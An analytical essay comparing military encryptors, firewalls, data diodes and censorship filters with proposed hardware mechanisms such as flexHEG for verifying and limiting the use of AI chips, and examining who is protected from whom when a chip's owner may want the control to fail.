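# Protecting the Owner or Constraining the Owner: Inline Security Devices as Precedents for AI Chip Controls

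## Inline security devices and the AI chip controls compared with them

An inline security device sits on a data path, so that traffic has to pass through it. Military encryptors, firewalls and data diodes all work this way, and governments and companies have bought them for decades to protect their own networks from outsiders. Since 2024 a small group of researchers has been working on a comparable component for AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. It would sit on the path that data takes into and out of the chip, but its rules could come from someone other than the chip's owner, such as a regulator or the parties to a treaty.

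Chips attract this attention because they are the part of AI development that outsiders can most easily monitor and restrict. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty proposed mechanisms and sets out the usual case. Large training runs use so much power that they are hard to hide, governments can block chip exports, and the number of arithmetic operations in a run gives a rough measure of the model's capabilities. Governments already use that number in their rules. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But developers report these figures themselves, and Ansari found no independent technical check on them in the EU, the United States or Britain.

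### One message, three boxes

Suppose an officer at one military base sends a report to another base over a network that outsiders can tap. The report first passes through a network encryptor, a box with one port for readable traffic and another for encrypted traffic. The box looks up which encryptor guards the destination, encrypts the whole packet, including the addresses of the sending and receiving computers, and wraps the result in a new packet that carries only the addresses of the two encryptors. An eavesdropper can learn that the two sites are in contact, when, and roughly how much they send. The second encryptor checks whether anyone has altered the packet, then decrypts it and passes it on, or blocks it if the check fails. Neither box examines the contents, so a virus in the report would get through. In the United States, the organisation that needs the link buys a model certified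 by the National Security Agency, and its own communications-security staff install the box, load the keys and list the sites it may contact. Such boxes typically erase their keys if someone opens the case, because anyone with the keys can read the traffic.

A firewall generally either passes a message unchanged or drops it. When a packet from the internet reaches a company's boundary, the firewall reads the source and destination addresses, the protocol and the port number (which indicates the type of service), and compares them with a list of rules, usually from the top down until one matches. If none does, a cautious configuration drops the packet. Most firewalls also keep a table of the connections that computers inside have opened, so they can let replies in and keep unsolicited traffic out. Some also scan the contents for known attacks, but they can't read encrypted traffic unless the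 company has the firewall decrypt it and encrypt it again. All of this is done with software and settings. The company buys the box, and its network staff write the rules and can change one in a minute, either deliberately or by mistake.

A data diode lets data through in only one direction and has almost no rules to get wrong. A power station might use one to send turbine readings to head office without giving an intruder there a way back to the turbine controls. In the common optical design, the sending half has a light source and no detector, the receiving half has a detector and no light source, and a single fibre joins them. No software fault or stolen password can make the detector send light back, though malware can still cross in the permitted direction. Many network protocols rely on acknowledgements from the receiver, which can't cross the diode, so a small computer on the sending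 side acknowledges the readings itself and sends them across with enough redundancy for its counterpart to repair losses. The plant's engineers make the one decision that matters, which way round to install the device, and to reverse it someone has to go to the cabinet and move hardware. A defence ministry that wants to bring files into a secret network and let nothing out would point the diode inwards.

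### The flexHEG proposal

The most developed design of this type for AI chips is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. An early version circulated in August 2024 as a memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024). A fuller account followed in April 2025, in a series of reports for ARIA, a British government research funder. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) credit the original concept to their co-author David Dalrymple and describe two main parts. The guarantee processor is a small, auditable processor that monitors the AI chip's use and checks or enforces agreed rules. The secure enclosure is a physical barrier around both the processor and the chip that reveals or responds to tampering.

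The guarantee processor could get its information from sources such as the chip's own performance counters or a meter on its power supply. For stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose an interlock, which is a guarantee component that sits on the chip's main data path so that data and instructions must pass through it. If everything that enters or leaves the chip goes through a component that outsiders can audit, nobody has to trust the chip's internals or persuade its designer to disclose them.

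Interlocks would track how many arithmetic operations went into a training run whose developer has promised to stay under some total. At the start, the operator switches every chip off and on again to clear its memory, and each interlock generates a fresh identifier and sets its operation count to zero. Before a chip sends results to another chip, its interlock sends a log of every chip whose work could have fed into those results and how many operations each has done. The receiving interlock adds any chips missing from its own log and keeps the higher count for chips listed in both. Petrie and Aarne keep a separate entry for each chip because a single running total would count some work twice. If one chip does 2,000 operations, passes the result to a second that does 1,000 more, and then gets it back, simple addition can give 5,000 when the true total is 3,000. They estimate that a log covering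 a million sources would take up about 30 megabytes, a small amount compared with the gigabytes that chips ordinarily exchange.

Data from outside the cluster is a weak point because a developer could bring in the half-finished results of an earlier run disguised as training text. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the interlock record a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of all incoming data. An auditor could later vouch for the data behind the hash, or the system could admit only data whose hash had been registered months earlier. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month wait, a developer who wanted to use 10²⁷ operations would have to chain ten runs over about two and a half years.

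The interlock could also encrypt what leaves the enclosure so that only approved chips could read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this would take between 0.5% and 11% of an Nvidia H100's computing power, depending on the connection. It is harder to decide how close to the chip the interlock should sit. It could be a block on the chip, a separate piece of silicon beside the chip, part of the memory, or a relay on the network. The closer it sits, the more data it has to carry. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips over Nvidia's NVLink connection, and 128 gigabytes a second over its connection to the wider network. Ansari says the published literature has not yet addressed how much sending all of a chip's traffic through the guarantee processor would reduce performance.

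Petrie and Aarne think the network interface card, which handles a server's traffic with the rest of the data centre, is the most promising place for an outside team to start. Modern cards already encrypt data at up to 800 gigabits a second and have programmable processors, and an operator can swap one maker's card for another's without anyone redesigning the AI chip. However, in Nvidia's NVL72 racks, 72 chips exchange data over NVLink without going through the network card, so an interlock on the card would miss that traffic unless it also read the chips' memory directly. The big cloud companies also have custom networking, which would cost them money to replace.

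The guarantee processor has to accept new software after it leaves the factory, because rules change and security holes turn up. On a consumer device, the manufacturer signs each update with a secret key and the device checks the signature. FlexHEG would replace the single manufacturer with a list of *n* named stakeholders, and the processor would install an update only if at least *k* of them had signed it. To check this, the processor computes a hash of the update and tests each signature against that stakeholder's public key, ignoring duplicates and signatures from anyone not on the list. A change to the whole system might need a supermajority and a small adjustment to one parameter fewer signatures, and an update could even change who has to sign the next one. Petrie and colleagues leave open who has this power over the rules, which could be the owner alone or a quorum of states.

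### Proving past use and limiting future use

A flexHEG device could prove what a chip has done or stop the chip from doing certain things later, and these two functions need different enclosures.

Proof depends on attestation, in which hardware cryptographically signs a statement about its identity and the software it runs. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the device, the device records what software it loads at start-up, and on request it signs that record for a verifier to check. Ansari describes a version already in Nvidia's H100, which uses keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture. A guarantee processor would go further and sign, for example, a statement that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, without revealing the exact number. A verifier could not trust such a statement if the owner could extract the key or reset the counter that tracks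 operations.

A tamper-evident enclosure, one built so that interference leaves traces an inspector can find, is enough for this job. Suppose a developer opens forty enclosures and falsifies the counts inside. Inspectors later find the damage and throw out everything those forty chips have signed. The verifier was misled for a few months, but now knows that the statements were false and who was responsible. The prospect of being caught deters a covert adversary, a party that breaks the rule only if it expects to get away with it. The seals needn't be perfect. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals can apparently be beaten, but think it would be hard to do this across a large share of a data centre without anyone noticing. The scheme works only if inspectors can get in and the response to the misuse can wait until they do.

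Evidence of tampering is not enough to enforce a limit on future use. If a state withdraws from a treaty that caps the size of training runs and cuts open the enclosures on its chips, the chips can then run without a cap. The damage proves only what this overt adversary, a party willing to break the rule openly, never tried to hide. So the enclosure has to be tamper-responsive, meaning that it must detect the interference and act before the attacker reaches the guarantee processor. Erasing the keys stops the chip from signing false statements, but the chip can still do arithmetic, so the response normally has to disable the chip itself.

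Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to build this. A fine conductive mesh in the enclosure wall changes its electrical properties when something cuts it, and a battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. If the sensors detect tampering, capacitors could send a destructive surge through the chip, which would suit a retrofit. Alternatively, thousands of antifuses (microscopic one-way switches) could change state and leave the chip inoperable, but these must be designed into the chip from the start. An intermediate option is a physically unclonable function, which derives the device's key from measurements of the enclosure, so that cutting the wall destroys the key. If the chip can't run without firmware that only this key unlocks, losing the key disables it. However, a single leaked copy of the firmware could work on every chip of that kind.

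Manufacturers have sold such enclosures for cryptographic processors for decades. Adapting them to an AI chip means getting up to 1,200 watts of heat out through the wall, and resisting attack may be an even harder problem. Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. Longview Philanthropy, a funder, goes further in its 2025 *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, doubting that any such hardware would hold against an overt adversary. Even sympathetic experts, then, think the enforcing version depends on a component that nobody has yet built to the necessary standard. The version that only verifies requires much less.

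The same distinction applies to updates. If a chip only has to prove what it has done, its owner can choose whether to install updates, because each attestation identifies the set of rules it refers to. But an owner could skip an update that makes the chip follow new rules they dislike. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose licences that expire. The chip stops without a new licence, and each licence sets a minimum software version. Short licences bring new rules into force sooner but make more work for operators, especially at sites with no internet connection. For those sites they suggest a data diode, which would let licences in and assure the owner that nothing leaves by the same route.

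### Where the proposal stands in late 2026

FlexHEG is still mostly a set of papers. Ansari, writing in April 2026, puts it in a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. That slightly understates the progress on individual components. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements, and a hardware team's undated entry in the PL Network directory reports demonstrations of prototypes at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere. According to a hiring notice by Jonathan H, the start-up TamperSec develops enclosures for AI hardware. But a power meter measures the chip's power from outside and does not sit on its data path. There is no public sign of a complete device that combines processor, interlock and enclosure, or of anything like it in large-scale use.

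Funding has been small by the standards of chip development. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists about $4.1 million in recommended grants, two-thirds of it from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The largest sums went to two engineering groups, Earendil ($1.34 million across two projects) and Amodo Design ($1.23 million). Longview Philanthropy expected to award between $2 million and $10 million through a call for proposals that also covered other mechanisms. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proponents ask for about $30 million over three years to build a mature prototype, which industry would still have to turn into a product.

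Petrie and Aarne wanted devices ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. For devices built into the chip, they estimated that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer started work until the new chips replaced the old ones in frontier development. If a manufacturer had started in April 2025, when their report appeared, that would have happened at the end of 2028 at the earliest. Retrofits could be ready sooner, which is a large part of the argument for using the network card.

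*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) moves the checkpoint further from the chip. It specifies a box for the links between a data centre and the outside world, where a company might otherwise put a firewall. The box would hash all the traffic for an outside verifier and overwrite the spare fields in packet headers, where an operator could hide messages. Passive optical splitters would let the operator confirm that the verifier receives only hashes. This too is a specification, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

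The Chip Security Act, the American rule closest to enactment, is more modest and is aimed at smuggling. In November 2026 Congress was considering including it in the annual defence bill. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would require some way of tracking chips' locations, through facility inspections, company attestations or a chip's replies to pings. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the Commerce Department would choose among these options and that periodic audits alone could satisfy the text. None of the options requires a guarantee processor on the chip's data path.

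### Two cards in the same slot

Amazon's Nitro system already uses network cards as a security boundary, moving sensitive operations onto the card to keep a server's virtual machines isolated from one another. Petrie and Aarne drew on it for their network-card interlock. The two cards could occupy the same slot, carry the same traffic and encrypt it with similar circuits. Nitro is an owner-protecting device because Amazon chooses the card, decides what it enforces and suffers if it fails. If several governments were among the stakeholders who approve a flexHEG card's updates, that card would instead enforce the governments' rule on its owner, and the owner might have more freedom to use its chips if the card failed.

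## Owner, operator, user and rule-setter: who is protected from whom

The comparison between Amazon's card and a flexHEG card treats the owner as a single party that bought the hardware, houses it and chooses what it does. With AI chips, different parties can fill these roles. Suppose a finance company buys 10,000 chips and leases them to an AI developer, which puts them in its own data centre and hires a contractor to run the machines. A regulator caps the size of training runs, and a device beside each chip counts operations. "The owner" could then mean the finance company, which holds legal title, or the developer in possession of the chips.

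Strictly, the owner is the party with legal title to the hardware, but here the owner also has physical possession of it unless stated otherwise. The operator configures and runs the hardware day to day. Users send work or traffic through it but can't change its settings. The rule-setter is the party whose policy the device enforces. The holder has physical possession of the device and authority over the site, and is usually also the owner. In the example, the finance company is an owner without possession, the contractor is the operator, the developer's researchers are users, and the regulator is the rule-setter. The developer is the holder, since it can unlock the building and decide who comes in.

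Who holds the keys also matters, because some keys decrypt traffic while others control the rule. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which a chip won't run without a licence. Each licence names one chip and carries a serial number, and the chip rejects numbers lower than the last one it used. Only the licence provider has the signing key, so the chip's operator can't make a licence, and whoever has the key can limit a chip in someone else's building.

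### Devices that restrain insiders

The people who have a military encryptor get very little say over it, so they might doubt that it serves them. Under the Department of Defense's *Communications Security* (2021), American military organisations normally have to buy their encryptors through the National Security Agency (NSA), which certifies the devices. The NSA also sets the operating procedures, runs facilities that produce keys, and audits the accounts through which units receive those keys. A unit has to apply for an extension to keep using a key past its planned life. Servicing of the device by an unqualified technician is a reportable security incident.

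The controls extend to individuals. In the US Navy's key-management manual, *EKMS-1E* (2017), every item issued needs a signed receipt, and two people must sign for a Top Secret key that is in physical form or unencrypted on a storage device. The workstation that manages the keys may run no other software. People who are about to get access also receive a warning, in DCSA's *COMSEC Access Briefing* (2021), that they face prosecution if they wilfully disclose what they handle. (DCSA is the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency.)

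But the briefing also warns that if someone compromises the system and nobody reports it, units will go on using it and may expose everything it ever protected. An officer might like to skip a key change on a busy night, but no unit benefits when an enemy reads its messages. The NSA restrains the operator on behalf of the government that owns the secrets, and largely for the operator's own good. Whether the operator owns the device makes little difference. The Department of Defense keeps a pool of encryptors to sell or lend to users with urgent, unbudgeted needs, and a borrower is as exposed as a buyer. It would be different if the authority that supplied the keys could use them to read the owner's traffic, as the American government proposed with the Clipper chip in the 1990s.

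Contractors are a less clear case. Under an older instruction from CNSS, the American committee on national security systems, a contractor that uses certain encryption products for information up to Secret thereby agrees to follow the government's rules. The secrets at risk belong largely to the government, so an unnoticed failure may do the contractor little harm. But the contractor also gains little from skipping the procedures, beyond saving time and money. The main danger is therefore neglect, which the government can deal with by inspecting sites and making named people responsible.

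A cross-domain guard looks more like a device meant to guard against the people around it. It is a gateway that checks what passes between networks of different sensitivity. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) lists the people the guard should withstand. Some are outsiders who come in through the less sensitive network, but others already have access to the more sensitive one, including careless users, administrators who misconfigure the guard or fail to patch it, and insiders who spy.

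Suppose an analyst with a Top Secret clearance tries to send a document to an unclassified address. A guard blocks anything that doesn't match a predefined rule, and a data diode pointing inwards lets nothing out. The analyst could hide the text inside an innocent-looking image, and according to the Australian guidance, a guard handling complex files can only reduce how much leaks this way. The analyst would benefit if these devices failed to protect the ministry. But the ministry runs the building and can search the analyst's desk, read the guard's logs and withdraw the clearance.

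The analyst's commander may have mixed feelings about the guard, because a faster link to another network helps the mission while part of the risk falls on everyone else connected to it. The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) addresses this by separating the owner of the system, the owner of the information, the official who authorises the system to operate, and a department-level risk executive who decides whether the connection is acceptable. If someone finds a guard running outside its approved configuration, the chain of command must hear of it immediately and decide whether to disconnect the guard. CSIAC (2024), a Defense Department information centre, reports that a White House memorandum of January 2022 also gave a national office authority over these systems. The commander might welcome a lax guard, but superiors can switch it off and replace the commander.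 Locks on nuclear weapons restrain military custodians in a similar way.

A company firewall that blocks gambling sites or personal file storage is a simpler case. If it failed, employees would have more freedom, but the company would have more malware and more leaked files. The employees are users, and even the network administrator who could add an exception works for the company. Ownership is different when employees read work email on their own phones and the company requires software that stops them from copying messages into other apps. The employee then owns and holds the device, and would find life easier if the software failed. The company's main leverage is its ability to cut off the email.

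### A filter that the provider did not choose

Russia's internet filter doesn't fit the pattern. Before 2019 the regulator, Roskomnadzor, kept a list of banned sites and left internet providers to decide how to block them. Providers used different methods, some more effective than others (Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues, 2022, *TSPU*). A law of May 2019 required them to install filtering boxes, known by the Russian abbreviation TSPU. Roskomnadzor distributes the boxes free of charge, tells providers where in the network to put them and decides what they block. In March 2021 it used them to slow Twitter in much the same way across the country, although Twitter's domains were not on the official list. Xue and colleagues found more than a million internet addresses behind such boxes, spread across 650 networks.

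The box sits on a private provider's premises and lines, but the provider doesn't control the settings. If the filtering stopped, the provider would lose nothing of its own and might gain a little. Telecompaper's *Mobile data traffic falls in Russia after internet restrictions* reports that mobile operators expected traffic to fall by 5% to 10%, apparently because of state restrictions on sites and apps. This is weak evidence of a motive to let the filtering fail, since a provider that charges a flat monthly fee can lose traffic without losing revenue. Subscribers would gain much more from a failure, but they have no access to the box.

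Providers have more reason to avoid a mandate if they have to pay for it. Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom offers smaller internet providers relief from surveillance costs* (2026) describes how large the burden of a different mandate, state surveillance, can be. Rostelecom wants the small providers' customers and most of their revenue in return for relieving them of that burden. The state supplies the filters free, which gives providers one less reason to resent them.

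Officials have since moved further towards using their own equipment. In the spring of 2026 Russia's digital ministry wanted mobile operators to identify foreign traffic themselves and charge customers extra above 15 gigabytes a month. By October it was considering imposing a cap through the TSPU boxes, apparently on home connections too, according to Meduza's *Russia still hasn't found an effective way to curb VPNs*. The state budget for the next three years includes a record 60 billion roubles for traffic filtering, Meduza reported in *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet censorship* (2026).

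### A test for the inversion

The encryptor, the guard and the office firewall protect an organisation from outsiders, but they also restrain its own employees or subordinates. The organisation runs the site and wants the device to work. The Russian provider also runs its site, but it has no such interest. The inversion is present when the party with possession and authority over the site gains if the device fails.

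An analyst who wants to open a guard's case has to do it before a colleague walks in, but a company that wants to open a device in its own data centre can lock the door, hire specialists, take a month and keep trying after ruining ten devices. O'Gara and colleagues describe the same change for chips. They write that hardware security has mostly protected users' secrets, whereas monitoring AI chips implies a threat model in which "the users themselves could be attackers". By users they mean anyone with physical access, including the owner.

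The test has to count the holder's gain before any penalty. A developer that fears a large fine may prefer its operation counter to work, but only because it might be caught otherwise. If penalties counted, a strict enough law would make every compulsory device qualify as owner-protecting, and a designer could no longer use the test to decide whom to defend against. The test also doesn't show how hard the holder will try to defeat the device. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale that starts with opponents who spend little on attacks and badly want to avoid discovery. An internet provider with a free filter in its rack probably belongs near that end, and a state that has openly left a treaty at the other.

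One device can pass the test for one function and fail it for another. A flexHEG device might encrypt a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and count the operations that went into them. The developer would lose its most valuable property if thieves got the encryption keys, but it could train a bigger model if the counter were reset to zero. Petrie and Aarne note that a thief might need to break into only one device, while an owner trying to get around a licensing rule might have to alter thousands or millions of chips.

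### Four ways to have an AI chip

A cloud company that rents out chips is in the same position as the employer with a firewall. It owns the chips and controls the building, the settings and usually the keys, while the tenant gets a login. A tenant might profit from reading another customer's data, but the company would lose business if that happened, so it wants its controls to work. Because tenants never come near the chip, the company doesn't need a tamper-responsive enclosure to protect it from them.

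Petrie and Aarne suggest that domestic regulators could use cloud companies as trusted intermediaries to verify how developers use their chips. For an international agreement, they think there may be no party that every side would trust with such a close view of its AI work. The arrangement also doesn't help with a developer that runs its own data centres.

Tenants may also want protection from the cloud company. Nvidia sells a feature called confidential computing, which is meant to hide a customer's data and model from whoever runs the machine. A cloud company that also develops AI could learn a lot from a rival's model, so the inversion is present for this function, and the tenant is the rule-setter. This case is unusual because the cloud company chooses to offer the restriction to attract customers who would otherwise stay away.

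When a developer leases a chip and keeps it on its own site, the finance company owns the chip but the developer has possession of it. If the lease forbids the developer to move the chips abroad, the developer gains and the finance company loses when a location check fails. Governments that export weapons have a similar difficulty with buyers. If the rule is a regulator's cap on training, the finance company may not care whether the cap works, as long as it receives the rent. It would care about a tamper-responsive enclosure, though, because it would lose its property if the developer cut into the wall and the enclosure destroyed the chip. The lease would have to make the developer pay for that loss.

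Smuggling shows why the test can't rely on legal title. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence that large numbers have reached restricted countries anyway. They discuss chips that can verify their location, which would give an honest owner an easy way to prove that the chips are where they should be and might help to find stolen ones. A smuggler who acquires one of those chips wants the location check to fail. The smuggler may have no valid title but can keep inspectors out, and the test is about that kind of authority. If the original buyer was part of the scheme, the location check worked against the owner from the day the chips arrived.

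Under a treaty, the device may have to guard against the state as well as the developer. Suppose a state has agreed to cap training runs and a private developer on its territory has the chips. If only the developer wants to cheat, the state's police can help the inspectors. But a state that wants to cheat can order the developer to cooperate with it and refuse the inspectors entry. The same device then has to withstand a government with its own laboratories. Petrie and Aarne add that such a state may have helped to design or manufacture the device, and could have built in a weakness that is very hard to find.

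But the state also has something to lose, because the treaty restrains its rivals. Suppose each of two states values the outcome at 4 if it alone exceeds the cap, 3 if both keep to it, 2 if both exceed it, and 1 if only the other does. A state goes from 3 to 4 if only its own devices secretly fail, but from 3 to 2 if the devices fail in both countries. So the test has to consider the case where only the holder's own devices fail. A state that finds a class break, an attack that works on every device of the same design, has a reason to use it quietly and a reason to worry that the other side has found it too.

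### When a cloud company enforces someone else's cap

It is least clear who is protected from whom when a government requires a cloud company to cap its tenants' training runs. The company still has possession of the site and authority over it, but the government sets the rule. Suppose the counting device reads too low, and a tenant exceeds the cap by renting 20,000 chips for an extra 30 days at $3 an hour each. The company takes in another $43 million. Most of that is a gain if the chips would otherwise have stood idle, but the company gains almost nothing from the device's error if other customers were waiting for them, because it could have earned roughly the same money without breaking the rule.

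The cloud company's other interests may matter more than the rent. If it has invested in the tenant, it benefits when the tenant trains a better model. If it is training a competing model, it may be worse off, and would want the cap to hold for its tenant, though perhaps not for itself. An investment or a change in demand could reverse the company's preference within months, with no change to the hardware. Devices built into the chip would take years to spread, so a regulator would have to choose a design long before it knew whether the company would want the cap to hold. The cautious choice is to assume that the company will want the device to fail, and to pay for the stronger enclosure.

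## What changes when the owner wants the device to fail

A regulator that assumes the owner will want the device to fail can take less comfort from the long service of encryptors and firewalls. The case for discounting their record runs like this:

1. Inline devices have stayed secure with the help of whoever possesses them. That party looks after the box, configures it, patches it and reports faults.
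2. A rule that costs the owner money or power removes the motive to help.
3. The owner also has time, spare devices and privacy that an outside attacker lacks.
4. So the record of devices that protect their owners is weak evidence about devices that constrain them.

The argument holds for most of what researchers want from AI chips, but every step needs some qualification.

### The help that encryptors get

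According to DCSA, American safeguards for encryption equipment cover it from creation to disposal. People do most of this work. The U.S. Air Force's *Reporting COMSEC Incidents* requires airmen, civilian staff and supported contractors to report anything that might have compromised the equipment or its keys, and the reports go as far up as the NSA. The Defense Investigative Service, a predecessor of DCSA, gave contractors similar duties, including controlling access and accounting for keys. If a courier leaves an encryptor on a train, its sensors may erase the keys when a thief opens the case, but somebody still has to notice that it is missing and tell the people who can cancel its keys.

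Banks have relied on the same kind of care. Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, describe a security module that banks used to generate and check customers' PINs. It was essentially a safe containing a small computer, which lost its cryptographic keys when someone opened the lid. A service engineer could have defeated it over two visits, but banks didn't consider this a problem because they kept the module under observation in a computer room and closely controlled service visits. The module's good record was therefore partly due to these precautions.

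The security of AI chips already on the market also depends on who has custody of them. Nvidia's *Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* lists software attacks, the replaying of old data and "basic physical attacks" among the threats that confidential computing should withstand, but it puts sophisticated physical attacks out of scope. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that makers of such processors have given up physical resistance to keep them fast, so customers have to trust the cloud company to guard the hardware. In 2025 researchers with physical access defeated the attestation behind these products, and Intel and AMD replied that such attacks were outside their threat model, as SecurityWeek reported.

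Bruce Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), on his blog Schneier on Security, that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves should guard against. AMD made a small concession in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, offering fixes for a different weakness that also requires physical access while maintaining that it had no obligation to cover it. Excluding physical attacks makes sense for a tenant who mainly fears hackers and other tenants, since the cloud company fears them as well and will keep them away from the hardware. But a regulator who fears the cloud company needs protection from the physical attacks that vendors exclude.

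But armies lose equipment to enemies and plan for it. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that an enemy's knowledge of a cipher system should not inconvenience its users, and designers have since made secrecy depend on a key that is easy to change. Many American encryptors are unclassified when they hold no key, though the government still controls them. A network can therefore survive even when a hostile party holds one of its devices, which seems to contradict the claim that security depends on the holder's help.

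The captured encryptor does show that good design can replace some of the owner's help. But when an encryptor is captured, the other units on the network still want the network to be secure, so they report the loss, change the keys and carry on. If a developer disables the counters in its own data centre, there is no friendly unit inside to report it. A captured encryptor is also of little use to the captor without keys, whereas an AI chip remains valuable without a working guarantee processor, unless the enclosure has disabled the chip.

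### An owner with no reason to help

An owner can undermine a device without attacking it, by not reporting faults that work in the owner's favour. If a firmware fault made a developer's operation counters read 3% too low, the developer could say nothing, whereas it would report a 3% overcount the same day. Over several years, the manufacturer would fix the faults that hurt owners, but many that favour them would remain. An encryptor's owner, by contrast, has reason to report any fault that lets an enemy read its messages.

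Designers can make some kinds of neglect disable the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip. Each block starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers on. It generates a random number and sends it out. If an authoriser approves the chip's use, they sign the number and return it as a licence. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops doing some small job the chip needs, such as routing data. The chip stops working if the owner does nothing, so the owner has to keep requesting licences and report any fault that stops them arriving. But this gives the owner no reason to report a fault that lets the chip run without a licence.

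Law is the obvious safeguard against an owner who wants the device to fail. A company consists of people who can go to prison, and some of them may refuse to cheat or may talk to the authorities. Petrie and Aarne expect that a company trying to get around domestic rules would involve only a few trusted employees, because of the risk of whistleblowers. The group can be larger, since dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's emissions cheating. Still, a large physical operation needs technicians, equipment and space, and each adds to the chance of a leak.

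The law is much less effective against a developer who stays silent about a fault. It can require developers to report faults, but a prosecutor then has to prove that someone knew about the undercount and chose to ignore it. Relying on the law here is also somewhat circular. If the threat of prosecution were enough to keep developers honest, regulators could accept the figures developers already report and wouldn't need a device. The device is meant to raise the chance of discovery, and it can't do that well if its own reliability depends on the owner's fear of discovery.

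### Time, samples and privacy

Anderson and Kuhn held that the critical question is always "whether an opponent can obtain unsupervised access to the device". They worried most about products that also gave the opponent many copies. A Cambridge team that worked out the layout of chips usually needed about six copies to get a layout right. A spy who steals an encryptor has only one copy, and its owner may already be looking for it. But a developer with 100,000 AI chips could write off six as faulty without attracting attention.

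Anderson and Kuhn also reproduce a classification of attackers that IBM researchers had devised:

- Class I attackers are clever outsiders with limited knowledge of the system and moderately sophisticated equipment.
- Class II attackers are knowledgeable insiders with specialised training and often very good instruments.
- Class III attackers are funded organisations that can assemble teams of specialists and may recruit insiders.

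The boundaries between the attacker classes were looser in practice. Students sometimes got into professional laboratories through their coursework, and pay-TV pirates could rent time on machines worth millions of dollars. The classes also rank attackers by knowledge and money, without accounting for whether the attacker has the device. A leading AI developer would be a class III organisation with class II employees, and it would have the devices in its own building.

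Ansari sorts the likely adversaries of AI chip controls into commercial companies, well-funded groups outside government, and states. Companies would mostly look for flaws in software or in the logic of the rules, and Ansari thinks current techniques such as signed firmware could in principle deal with them. Groups outside government could physically attack some chips. States have laboratories that can take apart almost anything, but even for them, altering thousands of chips one at a time would be implausibly expensive. Ansari therefore worries more that a state would plant a weakness in every chip during design or manufacture.

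Petrie expects a harder opponent than an ordinary company. His main case is a secret project with about $1 billion to spend, and his more ambitious case is a state that attacks its chips openly. In both cases he aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. A block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari suspects that a block would need more than 40,000 transistors once designers add the protections against eavesdropping and induced errors that smartcards have needed.

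Ansari's tiers could lead a regulator to underrate companies as adversaries. The biggest cloud companies spend far more than $1 billion a year on chips, so they could afford the sort of project Petrie has in mind. Their fear of being caught keeps them in the lowest tier, but a regulator can't count on that fear when deciding how strong to make the enclosure.

Encryptors already face threats from insiders. John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, sold key material to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until 1985, and the equipment did little to stop a trusted person with access to the keys. An owner who wants the device to fail therefore looks less exceptional, but the encryptors' record also looks worse. The Navy wanted its messages to be secret and could change its procedures after Walker's arrest. If the insider is the company itself, nobody above it has both the motive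 and the authority over the site to make such changes.

Some researchers have looked for ways to avoid storing anything worth stealing on the chip. In Petrie's main design, the blocks hold only a public key, which can check licences but can't create them. This is more difficult for location checks, which rely on a key inside the chip. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply to work out how far away the chip could be, and the key confirms which chip answered. An owner who extracted the key could leave a decoy to answer and ship the chip abroad.

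*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) replaces the key with a test of the chip's physical quirks. The chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which they reach it. Before the sale, someone runs the test on each chip with many starting numbers and stores the results. Later the server sends the chip one of those numbers that it has never sent before, and compares the chip's answer with the stored one. Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s and ran the test on each chip ten times with each of two starting numbers, for 480 runs in all. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time.

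Twenty-four chips is a very small sample, and Tee and Happel acknowledge that they have yet to establish whether the fingerprints remain stable over a chip's life, after transport or across a range of temperatures. An owner could also exploit the timing. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so making the test run just 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal at the speed of light to travel more than 4,000 kilometres and back. Fingerprinting removes the key as a target, but the owner still has unlimited time to study the chip and might learn to simulate it.

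### Owners who agree to the rule

Some owners would want the device to work. Petrie and colleagues present flexHEG partly as a way for states and companies to make credible commitments. Suppose two developers each promise to keep training runs under a cap for three years if the other does too. Each wants its rival to believe the promise, so both have good reason to install the devices properly, patch them and let inspectors in. When they sign, their incentives are much like those of encryptor owners.

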